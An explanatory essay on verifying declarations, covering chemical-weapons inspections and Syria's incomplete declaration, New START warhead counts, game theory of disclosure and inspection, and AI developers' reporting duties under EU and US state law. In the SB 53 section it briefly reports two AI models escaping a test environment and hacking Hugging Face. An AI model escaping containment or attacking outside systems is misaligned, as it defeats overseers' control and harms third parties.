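Routine inspectors go to declared sites, but the convention also lets any member ask the OPCW for a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The accused government can't refuse, and it may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, though it can limit what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

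No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the accused state has had time to clean up, inspectors may find nothing, which would strengthen that state's case. The council can also consider making the accuser pay for the inspection if it judges that the request was an abuse. A government that makes the first request may also expect one in return.

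The power may still deter some cheating, because a government that hides weapons can't be sure that nobody will use it. But that argument gets weaker each time a serious suspicion arises and no one makes a request.

Unlike the IAEA, which can itself request complementary access, the OPCW's staff can't start a challenge inspection. In March 2026, discussing allegations that fighters had used chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's director-general told its Executive Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). They had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action, so the matter stayed with the member states.

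### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a disarmament plan with Russia, and Syria joined the convention on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, and other states arranged their destruction. Inspectors confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria eventually declared had been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

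Inspectors could do all of this without knowing whether Syria had declared everything. In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to find out. Its specialists interviewed Syrian officials, studied documents, took samples and compared the results with the declaration. At a military research site they found traces linked to sarin and VX, although Syria had declared no nerve agent work there.

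Syria responded to the team's questions by changing its declaration. By 2021 it had made 17 amendments, one of which added a plant for producing the poison ricin. This long series of amendments, many made only after inspectors had asked about a gap, suggests that the government was admitting what it could no longer deny, though any large military programme may need a few honest corrections. From 2021 Syria also refused a visa to the team's lead expert, and the talks stalled.

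The team raised 26 issues, of which only seven have been resolved. The other 19 involve what the OPCW calls "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared, or that inspectors have not verified. Attacks gave more direct evidence of undeclared weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that Syrian forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Syria's declared stock had left the country three years earlier. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights, which they had never done to any state before.

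Throughout this dispute, Syria kept submitting some of its routine filings. In May 2024, President Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell seven months later, sent the OPCW a yearly declaration about industrial chemicals. Anyone who only counted the declarations received would have thought Syria was a cooperative member that filed slightly late.

Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors return in March 2025 and later handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited just over 20 of them. At that pace, visiting the rest would take more than four years.

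Evidence was lost in Syria even though the government was cooperating. In August 2025 experts from the old programme told inspectors of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW postponed its visit for security reasons and asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the team saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Someone may have taken the cylinders just to sell the metal, but inspectors can't tell from the scraps what the cylinders held.

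The clearest evidence came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions, including bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared locations. Flatoff reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. According to UN News, Syria still had to declare the weapons formally before destroying them under OPCW supervision.

By September Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical for making nerve agents that the OPCW had not known about, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). In August inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 undeclared, unfilled bombs. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

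Even a willing government may never produce a complete declaration. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said he did not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and the OPCW had to withdraw its staff in March 2026 because of the war with Iran.

The declaration was useful even though it was false. It led to the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the finds announced so far are small by comparison. The inspectors knew long before the government fell that the declaration was incomplete, but they lacked access to the people, documents and sites they needed to find out what was missing.

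### New START: counting the warheads on one missile

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The first START treaty, from 1991, had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads loaded on each missile, so neither side could work out the other's total from satellite images alone.

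Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location of each. Between exchanges they notified each other when something changed, usually within five days. They had sent more than 25,000 of these notices by early 2023.

Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. If the records placed a missile at one base and an inspector read its number at another, the records were wrong. If anyone found a missile that appeared in no record, that alone would show a violation.

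Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and ten of these could go to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the check worked like this:

1. The inspectors landed in the country and then named the base they wanted to visit. The base had to stop moving missiles.
2. Officers at the base told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
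4. The hosts opened its front end, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.

The check was effective because the officers had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false number might be the one tested.

Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and wants to hide 80 extra warheads, about 5% of the treaty limit. It could put one extra warhead on each of 80 missiles, or load more onto fewer missiles. If inspectors count the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles a year, the chance that they find at least one false number is:

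| Missiles with a false number | Extra warheads on each | Chance of discovery in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 2 | 65% | 96% |
| 20 | 4 | 40% | 79% |

In the first row, for example, each check has an 80% chance of missing the false entries, so the chance that all ten checks miss them is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A cheating country is less likely to be caught if it puts the extra warheads on fewer missiles, but each missile can carry only a limited number. If only one of the 400 missiles had a false number, ten checks would have only about a 2% chance of finding it. The countries could tolerate one extra warhead, though, because it would make almost no military difference.

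These figures are generous, because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases. But a warhead count has a great advantage over a plutonium balance, because measurement error can't explain a difference between three warheads and four. A single wrong count would therefore need an explanation at once.

Spot checks could not find a missile at a secret base, so the two countries relied mainly on satellites for that, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites. Daley describes research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to distinguish, with biotechnology, which is mixed into ordinary industry. Mobile missiles are harder to track than missiles in silos, so the identification numbers and movement notices were especially useful for them. The treaty also did not cover warheads in storage, which either side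 could have loaded onto missiles later.

### Suspension and expiry

The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they paused them because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but it stopped sending data and most notices. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sending its own later that year.

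The last Russian figure, for September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Before the suspension, the United States could have checked a Russian promise to stay within the limit against new lists, notices and inspections. Afterwards it had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, which are much better at finding a missile than at counting the warheads inside it. The American government reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023. This was not evidence of cheating, since Russia had started so close to the limit that even a small uncertainty prevented a judgement.

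In May 2023 the United States voluntarily published its total of 1,419 warheads and called on Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. Russia gained some information from the American figure but could no longer send inspectors to check it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did too, but he did not offer to resume inspections.

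The table compares the three regimes:

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report** | Political | Legal | Legal, until February 2026 |
| **Check** | No inspectors | Routine inspections; no challenge inspection so far | Data, notices, identification numbers and up to 18 inspections a year |
| **Participation** | A little over half of members in the early 2020s | 101 states for 2024, 76 of them on time | Both countries until 2023 |
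| **Known failures** | Did not reveal the Soviet programme | Syria's declaration still incomplete after 12 years | No inspections after March 2020; Russia stopped sending data in 2023 |

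## Why a state or company would report truthfully

Governments under all three treaties could gain from silence or a false report, and so could companies that report to regulators or the public. Economists and game theorists have studied when reporting truthfully would still be in their interest. That depends on whether anyone can check a claim, what the audience infers from silence, and what happens to a party that inspectors catch withholding or falsifying information.

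### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose five AI companies run the same safety test and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which company earned which, and they pay each company according to the score they expect it to have. A company can publish its score or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one.

If all five keep quiet, customers assume each company scored the average, 50. The companies that scored 90 and 70 would do better by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the three silent companies average 30, so the company with 50 publishes. The average of the remaining two is 20, so the company with 30 publishes as well. Customers can then work out the last score.

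Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he hides something only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as the full facts would justify. She therefore never underrates a product. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so she can't overrate some products without underrating others, and she ends up rating every product correctly. Vague claims don't help the salesman either, because if he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she concludes that it only just meets it.

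### What brings silence back

The result depends on strong assumptions, and in practice at least one of them usually fails.

The argument assumes that publishing is free. Suppose instead that each company loses the equivalent of 25 points by publishing, because it has to pay an auditor and reveal something useful to competitors. The companies with 90 and 70 still publish. But the company with 50 would be left with 25, and customers credit it with 30 if it doesn't publish, so it stays silent, as do the two below it.

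Customers also have to be able to trust the published number. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a law on truthful advertising might ensure this. Without something like that, the company that scored 10 could announce 90. Customers would learn to ignore all announcements, and the company that really scored 90 would gain nothing from publishing.

The assumption that fails most easily is that the audience knows what a silent party is holding back. Suppose only five of ten companies ran the test. The other five would also have averaged 50, but they have no result to publish. Customers can't tell which silent companies have a result, so the companies that scored 30 and 10 can hide among the five that never ran the test, and customers assume a score of about 41 for each of the seven. Milgrom recognised how strong this assumption is. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement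 "I have reported everything I know."

He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst fact she has seen. So if a developer ran twenty tests and showed five, a careful reader would assume the other fifteen results were no better than the worst of those five, but only if she knew that twenty tests had been run.

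Real audiences often lack the extreme scepticism of Milgrom's buyer. When China stopped publishing its plutonium stock, for example, analysts carried the old figure forward instead of assuming the stock had grown. Milgrom's argument also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. A high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator but attract a customer who wants to find flaws in its own software. If a company withholds its score, an outsider can't tell whether it was thinking of customers or regulators.

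Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is burdensome, adding informed parties can leave the audience worse informed, because one party may reveal less when others reveal more. When concealment is burdensome instead, disclosure by one party can encourage the others to disclose.

### Confessing to a violation

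A company that has broken a rule risks a penalty if it reports itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied how an authority could still persuade it to do so. If the penalty for an offence is 100 and the authority detects one offender in five, an offender who keeps quiet loses 20 on average. An authority that charges only 19 to offenders who report before they are caught therefore gives them a reason to confess.

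That discount barely weakens the deterrent, since someone considering the offence now faces an expected loss of 19 instead of 20. A full pardon would be a mistake, because a company could then commit an offence worth 5 to it, confess, and keep the 5. According to a research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013), pollution and inspections at manufacturing firms fell when firms that reported their own violations received reduced penalties, but both generally rose under policies that granted immunity.

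The authority saves effort because it doesn't have to find anyone who has confessed. Suppose 100 chemical spills appear in a river each year, and the authority investigates 20 of them and identifies the culprit each time. If the companies behind 90 spills come forward, it can investigate just two of the other ten and keep the chance of being caught at one in five. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they exchange a one-in-five chance of losing 100 for a certain loss of 19.

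The saving is much smaller when nobody can see the offence before an inspection. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 factories are breaking a rule and the authority inspects one factory in five. If 90 of the offenders confess, the authority still has 910 factories to watch, so it needs 182 inspections instead of 200. A secret laboratory is more like these factories than like the spills, because it is also hidden until someone inspects it.

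The scheme fails when the chance of detection is close to zero. At 1%, an offender who keeps quiet expects to lose only 1, so the penalty for reporting has to be below 1. Even then, the offender may stay silent because a confession could lead to a lawsuit, a lost contract or an inspection that turns up something else. The authority could restore the expected loss of 20 by raising the full penalty to 2,000, but a company might go bankrupt before paying it and a government might refuse to pay. South Korea's disclosure of its laser enrichment fits the model well, because inspectors were about to take samples at the laboratory and the chance of detection was no longer small.

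### Deciding whether to cheat an inspector

Game theorists have been studying arms inspections since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out a simple version. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. If it cheats and inspectors miss it, it gains *d*. If they catch it, it loses *b*. Let β be the chance that they miss it. Cheating then brings the state, on average:

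βd − (1 − β)b

The state does better by complying when this figure is negative, which happens when:

β < 1 / (1 + d/b)

In other words, the chance of detection has to be greater than d/(b + d). How good the inspectors must be therefore depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the penalty:

| Gain from cheating, compared with the penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
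| Half | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times | 80% |
| Ten times | 91% |

A company tempted to save a little money may comply even if inspectors are unlikely to catch it, but a government that values a bomb at ten times the cost of sanctions will cheat unless detection is almost certain. A penalty also deters only if someone can impose it. Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration, but the Security Council could not make the country comply.

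Officials have often complained that such models treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating. I think this also applies to voluntary reports, which are not even required by a ratified treaty.

Random checks on public transport show how inspectors and the people they inspect respond to each other. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. Once inspectors check 5% of passengers, dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it, since 5% of €60 is €3. If each check costs €1.50, the model predicts that about 2.5% of passengers will travel without a ticket, and that the fines will just cover the cost of the checks. Some cheating persists because if everyone paid, the operator would save money by cutting the checks,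 and passengers would start dodging fares again.

Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines for fare dodging covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, and that the inspectors had not allowed enough for differences in when and how often people travelled. An inspectorate whose visits are easy to predict has the same problem.

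An inspector can do better by publicly committing to a policy. In another of Avenhaus's models, inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides. The state cheats some of the time if inspectors decide case by case whether to check. But if they always check and credibly announce their alarm's sensitivity in advance, they can choose a sensitivity at which the state complies.

A declaration can raise the chance of detection without adding inspectors. Suppose a country has 100 sites that could hold nuclear material, and the inspectors have 100 working days a year. With no declaration, they need ten days at each site to measure what is there and determine whether it is legitimate. They can cover ten sites, so a violation at any one site has a 10% chance of being found.

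Now suppose the country declares material at ten sites and none at the other 90. The inspectors spend 50 days measuring material at five of the declared sites. At each of the other 90, they only need to check whether any material is present, which takes a day of wiping surfaces, so they can visit 50 of them. The chance of discovery rises to 50% at a site with declared material and about 56% at a site without it. If cheating is worth half the penalty, the country would have cheated before but will now comply. The improvement disappears if the secret site isn't among the 100 that inspectors know about.

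Avenhaus notes that inspectors need to check most where cheating would be most profitable, and that any cheating will be concentrated there too. If the penalty for cheating is 100, deterring it takes a 50% chance of detection at a site where cheating would bring 100, but only a 20% chance at one where it would bring 25.

### Companies that reported their own violations

American environmental law provides the best evidence on whether voluntary reports are a sign of good behaviour. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes violations that were repeated or caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy from 1997 to 2003.

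Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that had reported themselves with 19,298 that had not. They matched facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then compared how the number of toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank, and the number of Clean Air Act inspections changed in each group, using data from two years before the report to five years after it.

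| Change relative to similar facilities | All that reported themselves | Those with a clean record | Those with recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7%, which could be chance |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No detectable change |

The fall in releases was about 0.35 a year per facility, from an average of 1.7. A voluntary report was therefore a useful sign of better performance only when it came from a facility that already had a clean record. Regulators seem to have understood this, since they reduced their scrutiny only of those facilities. In the journal version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) again concluded that companies that reported themselves later improved, and that the lighter scrutiny they received was warranted.

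Two weaknesses make the result less certain. Matching can't rule out that a new, more careful manager both reported the violation and prevented the next spill. The toxic release figures also came from the facilities themselves, so a facility that expected fewer inspections might have begun recording its spills less thoroughly.

Fear of discovery appears to be an important motive. An earlier draft of *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes studies in which companies were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution, or where inspections were common, though not all research on the policy has found such a link. It also cites Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who suggest that companies don't use the policy for significant violations because doing so would leave them worse off. If so, the number of reports is a poor guide to the most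 important violations.

A Cato Institute research brief describes firms that had declared less revenue on their tax returns than the tax authority had evidence of. When the authority told them the size of the gap, they raised their declared revenue by almost exactly that amount, but they raised it by much less when they weren't told. A corrected declaration may therefore show only how much the checker already knew. Syria's many amendments can plausibly be read the same way.

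### Other reasons to speak or stay silent

Some states and companies report even though nobody could punish them for staying silent. A government that has no weapons programme may want its neighbours to know, so that they don't start programmes of their own. A company may hope to impress customers or persuade legislators that a new law is unnecessary. Toffel and Short point out that companies also use self-regulation to gain a better reputation than they deserve, or to cover up wrongdoing. A voluntary act distinguishes honest companies only if it is too risky for dishonest ones to copy. Almost any company can sign a code of conduct, but admitting a violation invites closer scrutiny from a regulator.

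An inspector can also reward honesty. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models an authority that can't use payments or fines and for which inspection is costly. If the authority can commit to a plan in advance, its best plan includes inspecting some parties at random and rewarding them when their reports prove true. The lighter inspections states receive after the IAEA's broader conclusion are roughly this kind of reward.

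Honest parties can also have good reasons not to report. A detailed account of how a company trained a model could help its competitors, and a list of sensitive sites could help an attacker choose targets. A written admission can become evidence in court, and a regulator that waives its own penalty may not be able to stop others from suing. The EPA's policy gave companies only a loose assurance that the agency would not refer them for criminal prosecution.

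Confidential reporting can reduce these costs. If sending scores to a trusted inspector lowered the five developers' cost of disclosure from 25 points to 5, the companies with scores of 50 and 30 would also report, leaving only the one with 10 silent. But customers would have no reason to treat the companies differently unless they learned something about the results. The inspector would need to publish at least a conclusion about each company, and customers would have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

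## What AI developers have promised, and are required, to report

Companies that train the largest AI models publish some of their reports and send others to regulators confidentially. Their first formal promises, made in 2023, included no penalties. As of 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its annual worldwide revenue for giving it misleading information.

### Promises without a regulator

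In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests they had run. The promise applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. The text gave no measure of power, so each company could decide whether a model qualified.

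In May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised to report publicly on their progress, but they could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They would share fuller details with "trusted actors", which could include their home governments.

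The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire that lets developers describe how they follow the code. About 20 organisations answered in the first round. Most questions are about a company's general practices, so readers learn little about any one model. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true. The scheme resembles the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, except that anyone can read the answers.

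None of these three arrangements requires a compute figure or sets a penalty for a false report. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company if its false public statements deceived consumers.

### A voluntary code for meeting a legal duty

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

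The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of such models, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most advanced ones. Under the safety chapter, a company normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models before releasing it. The company also reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must meet the AI Act's duties in another way (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The more than 180 signatories reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

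### Notification under the EU AI Act

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has to keep technical documentation, which includes the compute and energy used in training. The AI Office can ask for this documentation. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the public gets only a summary of the content used to train the model.

The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer that derives a smaller model from a larger one must also count the compute that went into the larger one. Otherwise a company could train a very large model, compress it, and report only the compute used in the compression.

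The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show that the threshold has been or will be met (European Commission's *Article 52*).

The rule about learning in advance matters because training can be quick. For example, the 20,000 chips that would need about 17 days for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^25 on the sixth day. If the two weeks began then, the notice could arrive after training had finished. But a developer that planned the whole run would know from the start that it would cross the threshold, so its notice would be due by day 14 at the latest.

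A provider can argue that its model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list does not have to include compute figures. A model's inclusion does not show that it exceeded the threshold, because the Commission can designate models below it on other grounds.

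Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require corrections and order a provider to withdraw the model, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can face this fine for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information when the Commission requests it.

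Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports, and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. That may be enough to examine a few models closely, but probably not to test every claim in every report.

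### The American rule that lapsed

The United States had a federal reporting rule before the EU's took effect. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry, to require reports from developers of the largest models. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

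Developers had to report to the Commerce Department the training runs they were conducting or planning, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. The reports were confidential. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully fails to provide required information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, the capacity of 100,000 of the chips in the example above. These reports could have helped officials check companies' claims about training. If a company had declared one small run but owned a cluster that could complete 50 such runs a year, officials would have had reason to ask what else the company was doing with it.

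President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration regarded Biden's AI policy as a barrier to innovation. He could end the reporting duty immediately because Congress had never written it into law. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

### California's SB 53

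California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It keeps the federal threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives a reason for replacing voluntary reports: major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

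A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model above the threshold or begun to train one. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires four main kinds of report:

| Report | Who must make it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; major changes published within 30 days |
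| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments and results | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days |

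If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

None of these reports has to include a compute figure. A company doesn't have to notify the state when a model's training crosses 10^26 operations, and it must publish a transparency report only if it releases the model. If a large developer keeps its most powerful model for internal use, the model may appear only in a confidential summary of risks. The developer can redact public documents to protect trade secrets or security, though it has to explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years.

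SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering mostly events that cause death, injury or large-scale harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

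SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they speak in good faith and have reasonable grounds. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies in such a statement breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

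Earlier versions of California's SB 53 were stricter, as was its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Before the final vote on SB 53, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and dropped independent audits, which were to begin in 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee had explained in an earlier analysis that the late start would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

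### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules.

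The final version of New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law than the original was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations is $3 million. The final law does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

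Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. It has the same maximum penalties as New York's and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). It goes further on audits, requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its public documents.

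The auditor will judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. That should reveal whether the developer ran the tests it promised. But developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promises few tests will find the audit easier to pass.

These state laws may not last. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Members of Congress have proposed several laws, including the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, but none had passed by early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer.

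### Where the compute figures go

The rules send compute figures to regulators more often than to the public:

| Arrangement | Compute threshold | What a regulator learns about compute | What the public must learn | Maximum fine for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Seoul and Hiroshima commitments | None | Nothing required | Nothing required | None of their own |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP | The figure, on request | Nothing required | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
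| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model crosses the threshold | The model's place on a list | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US federal order, 2023–2025 | 10^26 operations | Large training runs and clusters | Nothing required | $10,000, or a year in prison, for wilfully withholding information |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Nothing required | Nothing required | $1 million per violation, large developers only |

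A published figure for a model's training compute is therefore usually a company's choice or an outsider's estimate.

Every threshold in the table also depends on the developer's own count. A company that puts its total at 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26 falls outside SB 53 and doesn't have to explain its calculation. The EU is more likely to catch such an error, because the company would still be far above the EU's 10^25 threshold and would have to report. But a company that claimed 9 × 10^24 could avoid notifying the Commission, unless officials asked for its documentation or designated the model themselves.

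California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the definitions cover.

### The dispute over verification

SB 53 penalises false statements but provides no routine way to find them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the law will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also points out that the law sets no minimum standard for a safety framework. A company could say it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and could drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. SB 53 requires a company to justify major changes but sets no standard for the justification.

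The group calls the law a good first step and objects mainly to making it the national standard. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds similar gaps, including no independent audit and no dedicated regulator.

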